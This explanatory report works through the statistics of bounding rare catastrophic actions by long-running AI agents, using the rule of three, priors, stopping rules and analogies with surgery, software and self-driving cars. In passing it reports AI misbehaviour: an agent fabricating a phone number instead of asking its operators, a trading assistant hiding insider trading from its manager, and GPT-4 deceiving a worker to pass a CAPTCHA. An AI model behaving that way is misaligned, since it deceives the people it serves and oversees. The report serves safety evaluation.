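# How many incident-free agent-hours are needed to bound rare dangerous behavior in AI agents

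## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Most tests of agents take minutes or hours and end in a score. Companies, universities and independent groups have also begun to let agents run for much longer among live websites and real people. An *agent field experiment* is a run of this kind, in which one or more agents use real tools, usually including internet access, to work on open-ended goals over days or weeks.

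*Agents of Chaos* used a fairly typical set-up. Each agent ran as a long-lived service with a human owner, a virtual machine with lasting storage, and email and chat accounts through which outsiders could reach it. Nobody holds conditions fixed in such a run, so Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, a long-running public project, as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. The category overlaps with the "open-world evaluations" that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which are long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers run once or a few times and then study by reading the logs.

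Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to learn what agents are capable of. Other people run agents for weeks to learn about safety, and they have decent reasons. Some effects need time to build up. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a company's account of its own research platform, likens ordinary evaluations to exams and argues that drift in behavior shows only over longer periods. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company's real-world deployments, which include vending machines, are meant to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. There is also some evidence that long runs reveal problems that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access until it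 had added new safeguards. OpenAI's explanation was that a model that persists has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

All of this supports looking for trouble in long runs, but it is less clear what to conclude when none appears. If a team runs its agents for two weeks and finds nothing worse in the logs than wasted money and a few strange emails, the agents may be safe, or they may behave dangerously too rarely for two weeks to reveal it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for chat models, which can give safe answers throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once they handle billions of requests.

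Medicine and software engineering faced this problem first. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication absent from a series of operations can still happen. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that demonstrating the reliability of life-critical software takes an impractically large amount of testing. Developers of self-driving cars faced the problem later, when they had to ask how many miles a car must drive without a death before anyone can call it safer than a human driver.

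### Three questions about a behavior

People who disagree about what a field experiment proves are often asking different questions. They may want to know whether a behavior can happen at all, how often it happens, or whether they can rule out a rate above some level, and they need different evidence to answer each question.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a behavior can happen, but it is of almost no use for estimating how often. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, found in their logs that an agent had invented a phone number to fill in a form instead of asking its operators. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute of research on covertly misbehaving AI, cites a study in which a simulated trading assistant acted on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers who ran that study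 called it an existence proof and declined to infer how likely the behavior was in practice.

Even an existence proof holds only for the conditions that produced it. Summerfield and colleagues examine the well-known story that GPT-4 hired and deceived a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. A researcher had suggested the hiring platform and done the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish *capability*, the ability to perform an act, from *propensity*, the tendency to attempt it. A model that does something on instruction has shown only capability. Although one case proves that a behavior is possible, no number of uneventful weeks can rule it out.

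To learn how often a behavior happens, an analyst needs several events and a count of the occasions when it could have happened. Summerfield and colleagues draw their warning from the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers wrote down the most impressive signs their chimpanzees made but did not work out how often such signs would come up by chance. The field's claims collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented and analyzed every interaction between one chimpanzee and his trainers.

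A rate estimated from only a few events is very uncertain. If an analyst sees exactly one event in a month of running, the 95% interval for the true average is 0.03 to 5.6 events a month, a range of more than two hundredfold. With ten events, the interval is 4.8 to 18.4, a range of a bit less than fourfold. A good estimate requires many events. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how often a chat model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate was 35 per 100,000 responses in a sample of about 700,000. That is roughly 250 cases, so the 95% interval extends about an eighth either side of the measured rate.

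Waiting for 250 catastrophes, or even ten, would be unacceptable, so for the worst behaviors the useful question is whether an analyst can rule out a rate above some level. Of the three questions, this is the only one that a run without any events can help answer. The analyst needs enough exposure, meaning enough operation that a behavior at that rate would very probably have occurred at least once.

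Williams and colleagues give an example from chat traffic. Before looking at a new model's production data, they committed to a test for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had yet catalogued. They assumed that at most ten new kinds existed and that their audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286%, about one response in 35,000, would appear twenty times on average among 700,000 responses, and very rarely fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind, so if both assumptions hold, they could rule out new kinds at or above that rate, but not rarer ones. They note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance that it never appears is about 90%.

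### Terms for a rate and its bound

An *event* is one occurrence of the behavior whose rate the analyst wants to bound. It can be mild, such as emailing a stranger without permission. The events that worry people most are *catastrophic actions*, which are actions by an agent that cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm. This definition leaves unclear whether, for example, deleting a company's customer database counts if the company restores it from a backup the next morning. Analysts have to state their exact criterion before they read the logs, because afterward they can nearly always find an interpretation under which no event occurred.

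The amount of time agents run is usually measured in *agent-hours*. An agent-hour is one agent operating for one hour, so ten agents running for three hours each make 30 agent-hours, as does one agent running for 30 hours. *Exposure* is the amount of operation in which an event could have occurred and been recorded. Hours that an agent spends waiting for a web page that never loads, or running after the logging software has crashed, add little or nothing to exposure.

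For some behaviors it makes more sense to count runs or tasks than hours. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) measures exposure as the number of attempts an agent gets before its budget runs out. Bouke objects that most published evaluations report one rate at one fixed limit, from which a reader cannot recover the risk per attempt. A rate is also hard to use without its unit, because "one in a thousand" could mean per hour, per task or per month-long run. For an agent that works around the clock, one in a thousand per hour is about 700 times as high a rate as one in a thousand per month-long run.

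A *clean record* is a stretch of exposure in which no event was recorded, even if some occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper in medicine, recommends that anyone who reads that a drug trial found no serious side effects ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions apply to agents. The first may be harder to answer, since the logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and Kapoor and colleagues warn that any single pass through them might miss something notable.

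An analyst can use a clean record and its exposure to calculate an *upper bound*, the highest rate that the record does not rule out at a stated confidence level. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have been unlikely. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound should not be read as an estimate of it.

The *confidence level* is how often the method gives a bound at or above the true rate when its assumptions hold. Bounds in this report use the customary 95% level unless stated otherwise. If a hundred teams each ran their own experiment and calculated a 95% bound, on average at least 95 of them would get a bound at or above the true rate for their agents. The rest would get a bound that is too low, and they could not tell this from their own records. The confidence level is not the probability that a particular agent is safe, which also depends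 on what the analyst had reason to believe about that agent before the run.

### A hundred agents for a week

Suppose a laboratory runs a hundred agents around the clock for a week (168 hours). The exposure is 16,800 agent-hours, assuming that every hour counts and that the laboratory would notice any event. Suppose also that the agents' true rate is one catastrophic action per 100,000 agent-hours, but the laboratory does not know this.

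At that rate, the expected number of catastrophic actions in the week is 16,800 divided by 100,000, or 0.168. If the rate is constant and the events are independent, the probability that the laboratory sees none that week is exp(−0.168), or about 85%.

Now suppose the laboratory takes the incident-free week as reassurance and a customer deploys 10,000 of the same agents. Together they accumulate 10,000 agent-hours every hour. At one catastrophic action per 100,000 agent-hours, the fleet produces one about every ten hours, or about 17 in its first week. Each agent is as dangerous as it was in the laboratory, but there are now a hundred times as many agents.

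The same calculation for other true rates gives a feel for which dangers a week like this would reveal.

| True rate of catastrophic actions | Chance that 100 agents pass a week cleanly | What a fleet of 10,000 agents would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 agent-hours | about 1 in 20 million | ten an hour |
| 1 per 10,000 agent-hours | 19% | one an hour |
| 1 per 100,000 agent-hours | 85% | one every ten hours |
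| 1 per 1,000,000 agent-hours | 98% | one every four days or so |

A clean week is strong evidence against the rate in the top row and mild evidence against the second. It barely helps distinguish the third from the fourth, although that difference would matter a great deal to the customer.

A group's risk can also be calculated from the risk of a single agent. At one catastrophic action per 100,000 agent-hours, each agent has about a 0.17% chance of causing at least one in a week. Bouke gives the probability that at least one of N independent agents goes out of bounds as 1 − (1 − F)^N, where F is the probability for each agent. For a hundred agents this is 15%, which matches the 85% chance of a clean week, and for 10,000 agents it is close to 100%.

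Bouke adds that independence is a separate assumption, because agents that share a model or an environment may fail together. The probability that at least one agent fails can then lie anywhere between F and N times F (or 1, if that is smaller). If all hundred agents either fail together or not at all, the chance of a clean week is 99.8%, compared with 85% under independence, even though no individual agent is safer.

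The laboratory has to estimate the rate of catastrophic actions from the incident-free week alone. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at about three divided by the number of agent-hours observed, so the laboratory can rule out rates above roughly one catastrophic action per 5,600 agent-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 agents would produce one about every 34 minutes.

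## Calculating an upper bound when no event has been seen

The usual way to show the uncertainty in a proportion is to add a margin of error on either side of the observed value. This method fails when no events have been observed, because the margin depends on the observed proportion and is zero when that proportion is zero. McGill University's *the ‘proportion’ parameter (π)* (2022), a set of course notes, gives the example of zero positives in five observations, for which the standard formula produces a 95% interval from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, the same result for five incident-free agent runs would mean that the agent can never misbehave.

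The method recommended in the notes is to reason in the opposite direction, from a supposed true rate to the data, as the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. The analyst calculates how probable the data would be at that rate, then raises the rate until the data become too improbable to accept. For a clean record and 95% confidence, the upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no events falls to 5%.

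Doctors know the result as the rule of three, mostly through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 paper by Louis. Hanley and Lippman-Hand had in mind cases such as a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. Another of their examples is a contrast medium, which radiologists give patients to make tissue show up on a scan. The old medium caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new one then found no reactions in 167 patients. Three divided by 167 gives an upper bound of 1.8%, so the new medium could still have been twelve times as risky as the old one.

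### A probability per run

Suppose that each run of an agent has the same probability p of containing an event, and that the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The three comes from taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

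Eypasch and colleagues went through the same steps for surgeons and applied the rule to well-known series of keyhole operations. None of the series had reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% of operations for the most informative series to 12% for the least.

The rule of three is a good approximation for all but the smallest samples. After 30 clean runs, it gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with an exact bound of 9.5%. After 122 clean runs, it gives 2.46%, compared with 2.43%. The rule's bound is always slightly higher than the exact one, so it errs toward caution.

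Browne's letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) responds to the paper by Winkler and colleagues and deals with small samples. He calculates that 3/n is 7.8% too high at 20 observations and at least 20% too high below nine. He proposes 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is accurate to about 1% for three or more observations. The letter misprints the exact formula, with 0.95 instead of 0.05, an error Winkler and colleagues corrected in their reply. For 122 clean runs, the misprinted formula would give a bound of 0.04%, nearly sixty times too low, so it is worth testing any home-made function on a case with a known answer before using it on agents.

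### A rate per agent-hour

Runs often differ in length, and an agent can do several dangerous things in one run, so a rate per agent-hour is usually more convenient. As in the laboratory example, the chance of a clean record of T agent-hours is exp(−rate × T) if the rate is constant and events occur independently. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

exp(−rate × T) = 0.05, so rate = 2.996/T

The only approximation here is rounding 2.996 to 3. For the laboratory that ran a hundred agents for a week, T is 16,800 and the bound is one event per 5,608 agent-hours.

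The laboratory could instead have counted a hundred week-long runs, for which the exact formula gives a bound of 2.95% per run. This agrees with the hourly bound, because an agent with a rate of one event per 5,608 hours has a 2.95% chance of at least one event in 168 hours. The laboratory would therefore gain nothing by splitting each run into 10,080 minutes and claiming a million clean observations. The bound per minute would be tiny, but the bound per week would still be 2.95%.

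Both derivations assume that every unit of exposure carries the same risk, independently of the others. This may not hold for agents that share a model or a website.

### Other confidence levels, and records that contain events

Course solutions from the University of Helsinki derive the multiplier for any confidence level as −ln(α), where α is the accepted chance of error (0.05 at 95% confidence). The multiplier is 2.30 at 90% confidence and 4.61 at 99%, so moving from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more incident-free hours for the same bound.

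After n clean trials, some people assume that the next trial will produce the first event and report a rate of one in n + 1. This is less cautious than it sounds. Scholz (2007) calculated in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* that this figure, read as an upper bound, has a confidence level of only about 63%. An agent with a true rate of one event per 16,800 agent-hours would get through the laboratory's week without an event 37% of the time.

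If the record contains events, the upper bound is the rate at which seeing that many events *or fewer* would have a 5% chance. After one event, the equation is exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, where m is the rate times the exposure T, exp(−m) is the chance of no event, and m × exp(−m) is the chance of exactly one. The numerical solution is m = 4.74. The same procedure gives the other multipliers in this table. Dividing a multiplier by T gives the bound.

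| Events in the record | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 3.89 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 5.32 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 6.68 | 7.75 | 10.05 |

Suppose that at the end of the week, the laboratory finds in its logs that an agent has wiped a customer's only copy of its records. The laboratory can now rule out only rates above one catastrophic action per 3,500 agent-hours, rather than rates above one per 5,600. For a fleet of 10,000 agents, the upper bound rises from one catastrophe every 34 minutes to one every 21 minutes.

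The upper bound changes only modestly. The larger change is that the report can now include a lower bound. Scholz's formula for one event gives 0.0513 divided by the exposure, which is about one event per 330,000 agent-hours here. Even at that rate, the fleet would produce a catastrophic action about every 33 hours. Until that evening, a rate of zero was still possible, because a clean record cannot exclude it.

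Statistical software can give a higher upper limit than the table because many programs treat a 95% interval as having 2.5% in each tail. Conroy (2008), answering a question about the statistics package Stata, entered zero events in 1,000 units and got an upper limit of 3.69 per 1,000 instead of 3.00, because Stata had printed a one-sided 97.5% limit. The online calculator StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* also puts 2.5% in each tail unless the user changes the setting. After one event, the two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 5.6 events, while the table has 4.74. Either figure is a valid bound, but anyone reporting one has to state which it is. Readers can check their calculations against Scholz's example of 12 events in 1,600 trials, where the observed proportion is 0.75% and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.21%.

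### What the 95% refers to

A statement such as "we are 95% confident that the rate is below one per 5,600 agent-hours" contains two probabilities, and Scholz points out that they concern different risks. The rate concerns what the agents will do in future under the same conditions, while the 95% concerns the chance that the data were lucky. A UCSF textbook chapter claims that P-values and confidence intervals are the most widely misunderstood area of epidemiology and statistics.

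An example with made-up numbers shows how far the 95% confidence level can be from the probability that an agent is safe. A company tests 1,000 agent models for 3,000 agent-hours each. Of these, 900 are dangerous, with a true rate of one catastrophic action per 1,000 agent-hours, and 100 are harmless, with a rate of zero. Each dangerous model has a 5% chance of finishing its test without a catastrophic action, so about 45 of them do, along with all 100 harmless ones. These 145 models all have the same 95% upper bound of just under one catastrophic action per 1,000 agent-hours, and 31% of them are dangerous. If only 100 of the 1,000 models had been dangerous, about five would have passed along with 900 harmless ones, and the dangerous share would have been about 0.6%. The bound would have been the same, because it doesn't depend on how many of the tested models are dangerous.

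Eddings, in the other of the Browne and Eddings letters, proposes reporting the factor by which a clean record should change a reader's odds that a model is dangerous. A clean record is 20 times as probable if the rate is zero as it is if the rate is at the exact 95% bound. Readers can apply that factor to their own starting odds. In the company's first batch, the odds were nine to one that a model was dangerous. After a clean test they are nine to twenty, or the 31% probability given earlier.

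The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. An agent with 300 incident-free hours gets a bound 100 times as high as an agent with 30,000, but only because people have watched it for less time. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about small series of surgical cases.

Using the upper bound as an estimate can distort later calculations, and not always in the cautious direction. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) analyzes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to have the disorder, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate, but the program had never recorded a false positive. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 as the rate gave a 1.7% chance that she had the disorder, while using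 a best estimate of about one in 14,000 gave 5.3%. The bound made the disorder seem less likely because it assumed that false positives were more common.

A team that monitors agents could make the same mistake. If its alarm goes off after 13,000 tasks without an alert, a deliberately high estimate of the false-alarm rate makes a real incident look like a probable false alarm.

### Starting from a prior

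Stating the probability that a rate is below some level requires a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible rate was before the run. Combining the prior with the record of the run gives a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is afterward.

The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. After T clean agent-hours, the plausibility of a rate is proportional to exp(−rate × T), and 95% of the total plausibility lies below 2.996/T. This is exactly the same bound as before, but the analyst can now say that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower, if the flat prior fairly described what was known. For a probability per run, the two bounds are nearly equal. Jovanovic and Levy (1997), in *A Look at the Rule of Three*, re-examined the rule's derivation and its validity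 in small samples and proposed alternatives. According to Winkler and colleagues, Jovanovic and Levy's Bayesian version with a flat prior is 3/(n + 1). For the 167 patients, that changes the bound only in the fourth decimal place.

The proviso matters because a flat prior is a strange assumption for a rare event. Winkler and colleagues point out that it puts half of the probability on values of p above 0.5. For agents, this means assuming, before the first run, a 50% chance that most runs will end in catastrophe.

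Other priors that statisticians intend to be neutral give different bounds after a clean record. The best known is the Jeffreys prior, which for a rate per hour is proportional to one over the square root of the rate and so gives more weight to low rates. Its 95% bound is about 1.92/T, or 36% below the rule of three. Another common prior, used for a probability, puts all its weight at zero and one and gives a bound of zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is really uninformative in this situation, and that analysts should choose one that reflects what they know.

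Jovanovic and Levy also allowed for some prior knowledge, with a bound of 3/(n + b) in which a larger b stands for greater initial confidence that the risk is low. An analyst can think of such priors as imaginary earlier data. For the laboratory's clean week, four starting points lead to these bounds:

| Prior | 95% upper bound after the clean week |
|---|---|
| Flat | one per 5,600 agent-hours |
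| Jeffreys | one per 8,700 agent-hours |
| Optimistic: flat, plus an earlier clean week of the same size | one per 11,200 agent-hours |
| Sceptical: flat, plus one event in an earlier 5,000 agent-hours | one per 4,600 agent-hours |

The differences can be much larger. For the contrast medium, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior whose average equaled the old medium's known risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients had no reaction, their 95% bound was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. They regard this as an advantage of using all the available information, but it also calls for caution. A medium exactly as risky as the old one would have had a 78% chance of causing no reaction in 167 patients, so the data were hardly enough to distinguish the two. Yet the calculation gives a 95% probability that the new medium is safer. Nearly all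 of that confidence came from the shape of the prior, which put most of its weight on risks very close to zero. When Winkler and colleagues kept the same average but varied the strength of the prior, the bound changed substantially, though it never rose above 0.4%.

An informative prior is legitimate if the analyst fixes it before the run, gives reasons that an outsider can check and shows how the answer changes under other reasonable priors. The reasons might come from field records of an earlier version or from engineering evidence about an agent's safeguards. In their reply to Eddings, Winkler and colleagues similarly ask experimenters to report the likelihood, commit to a prior and test how sensitive the result is to it. For agents, it seems wise to report the plain 3/T bound as well, because developers and their critics are likely to start from very different priors.

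Switching to the Jeffreys prior because 3/T came out higher than hoped isn't legitimate, since it would cut the bound by a third without any additional agent-hours. The prior also can't be based on hours included in T, because those hours would be counted twice.

### Decisions that have to come before the data

The 5% in the rule of three is the chance that a dangerous agent passes a test whose length and pass mark the analyst fixed in advance. If the analyst can change either after seeing results, the chance is no longer 5%.

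The worst case is a team that restarts its count of agent-hours after every event. Suppose its hundred agents have a true rate of one catastrophic action per 5,600 agent-hours, or about three a week. Each week has a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that no catastrophic action occurs. The chance of at least one clean week is 40% over ten weeks and 93% over a year. If the team dismisses the earlier weeks as early problems and reports "a clean week of 16,800 agent-hours", it will eventually be able to publish the same reassuring bound however dangerous its agents are. Restarting the count is reasonable after a real change to the agent, but the team should then report how many times it has started the count.

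Extending a run after seeing an event is less blatant. Suppose the laboratory wants to rule out rates above one per 5,600 agent-hours and sees one event in its week. Using the multiplier of 4.74, it calculates that it needs 26,600 agent-hours with no further events, so it runs the agents for another 9,800. An agent with a rate right at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing to 7.6%, even though each calculation looks correct on its own. A second extension under the same rule raises it to 9.4%. The laboratory can avoid this by planning the extensions beforehand and using larger multipliers to compensate for the extra chances to pass.

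Some stopping rules leave the bound valid. A team may stop because its budget ran out at a time unrelated to the agents' behavior. It may also plan to stop at the first event, which is the only acceptable plan for catastrophic actions. This second rule changes the calculation because the length of the run is no longer fixed, just as the sample size isn't fixed in the McGill notes' example of a pilot study that recruits until it has found five willing people. If the first event ends the run after t agent-hours, the bound depends on how likely a dangerous agent was to last that long, and at 95% confidence it is 3/t. A team that had planned to run for t hours regardless, and saw one event, would have to report 4.74/t. If nobody wrote the plan down, the larger figure is safer.

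Stopping can also make the bound looser than necessary. Decision Science News simulated series of trials that stopped halfway to their first defect, and almost all of the rule-of-three bounds were above the true probability. The calculated chance that the bound is too low for such a series is only about 1 in 400.

A Bayesian posterior that uses the whole record doesn't depend on the stopping rule, and neither does the factor that Eddings recommends. But no method can correct for events that the analyst has left out.

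The definition of the event can be adjusted in the same way. Suppose an analyst checks the logs for twenty kinds of serious misbehavior, such as leaking passwords, sending money to strangers or deleting backups. Suppose also that each kind occurs independently at a true rate of 3.5/T, or 3.5 events on average in a record of this length. Each kind then has a 3% chance of being absent from the record, and the chance that at least one of the twenty is absent is 46%. If the analyst reports a bound of 3/T for whichever kind is absent, this method has a 46% chance of producing a bound below the true rate.

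Narrowing a definition has a similar effect. If the laboratory finds its wiped customer records and then decides that only incidents affecting more than one customer count as catastrophes, the count returns to zero and the bound falls back from one per 3,500 agent-hours to one per 5,600.

The simplest way to handle twenty kinds of event is to define the event in advance as any of them. If none occurs in T agent-hours, 3/T bounds their combined rate, and therefore the rate of each one. If the analyst wants separate bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence, even when some kinds do occur, each bound has to use an error chance of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The multiplier for a kind that never occurred then rises from 3 to −ln(0.0025), or 5.99. Reaching the same bound takes about twice as many hours without that kind of event, but the analyst can then pick out any of the twenty afterward.

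## Choosing the rate to rule out and the hours that requires

The rule of three also works in reverse. An analyst can divide three by an unacceptable rate to get the number of incident-free hours that would rule it out at 95% confidence. Choosing the rate is much harder, and engineers who work on self-driving cars and aircraft software have been arguing about it for years.

### How many miles without a death

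Between 2009 and 2015, Google's self-driving cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles it would take to compare such cars with human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate from crashes on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven (32,719 deaths in total).

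Kalra and Paddock began with the most favorable case, in which self-driving cars never kill anyone. Ruling out a rate above 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence then takes 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which they note the automotive industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, 64 million miles would be enough.

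Real cars will eventually kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to give a decent estimate of their death rate. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √x deaths, or 1.96/√x of the total. A 20% margin therefore requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

Showing that the cars are modestly safer than people takes even more driving. If their true death rate is 20% below the human rate, 5 billion miles of driving gives only a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement. An 80% chance requires about 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars roughly 500 years. Both figures appear in the report, which is probably why people who cite it disagree about the mileage. The 11 billion figure is better for planning, since few developers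 would run a test that a car that is actually safer fails half the time. The mileage rises steeply as the improvement shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
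| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes require far fewer miles than deaths because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would rule out an injury rate above the human one, but after 10 million miles without a death, the cars could still be 27 times as deadly as human drivers. A warning in Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles of driving would not support statistical conclusions about safety is therefore right for deaths but too broad for injuries.

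A larger fleet can drive the required miles in less time. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculates that 10,000 cars driving around the clock would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But testing 10,000 driverless cars on public roads would already be deployment, and Kalra expects widespread deployment to be the true test.

Kalra also treats the benchmark as a choice. She thinks it is sensible to allow the cars once they are safer than the average human driver. She also points out that allowing slightly worse cars could save more lives overall if developers used the early experience to improve them quickly, but that it could also cause a backlash that stopped the industry. The human rate is also changing. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and 173 million death-free miles would have been enough to rule out that rate.

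### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build flight-control software faced the same problem earlier, with a much lower target failure rate. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, started from the usual requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission fails once in 10 billion hours on average. That is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Ruling out higher rates at 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures. Butler and Finelli added that such systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

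They used *ultrareliability* for rates below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or one in 10 million hours, and *moderate reliability* for rates between that and one in 1,000 hours.

Some teams repair the software after each failure and extrapolate the improvement, but this does not avoid the long wait. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight-control target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. Developers who patch an agent after every incident have the same problem, because incidents become too rare to learn from long before the rate is low enough.

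Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion about what testing can show. Under the flat prior, for example, a program that has run for T hours without an event has a T/(T + t) chance of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 event-free hours, it has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 and a 90% chance of getting through the next 111. For a 90% chance of a billion event-free hours, testers would first have to observe nine billion event-free hours.

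Testing can still support useful claims about less extreme rates, though Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that science can justify as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they follow a standard without trying. He accepts that quantifying reliability won't be practical in every case.

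### What self-driving fleets have shown since

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its latest comparison with human drivers, published on September 24, covers five metropolitan areas and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo reports percentage reductions in crashes, which are easier to judge as counts. The counts can be calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided.

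| Severity | Crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The data are sufficient to show a large difference for all three severities, even the one with only three crashes. The multiplier for three events is 7.75, so the upper bound on the rate of those crashes is one per 35 million miles, while human drivers have one per 4.7 million miles.

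A percentage reduction can be misleading when the record is clean, as Waymo's figures for single cities show. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none there. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same 67 million miles, so the clean record is very strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers. In Austin, they would have had between three and four, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of a clean record. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about two, and the chance of a clean record would have been 15%, so the Atlanta figure alone is compatible with no improvement.

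Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities, and does not report them separately. Its total mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have caused 2.96 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly miss the 95% confidence level. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles. The comparison is rough because Waymo's analysis covers city streets but not freeways and counts vehicles in crashes, while the national rate counts people killed on all roads.

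The billions of miles in Kalra and Paddock's report are needed to detect small improvements over human drivers, but Waymo's improvement may be large. If its cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they cut injury crashes, they would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two deaths in 578 million miles. Passing would rule out the human death rate at 95% confidence. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March. The fleet is adding about 4 million a week and would reach 578 million in roughly a year and a half.

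Waymo analyzed its own product, but outsiders can check much of the analysis because the crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and Waymo publishes the underlying data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered an earlier 50 million driverless miles and found that the cars' rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'.

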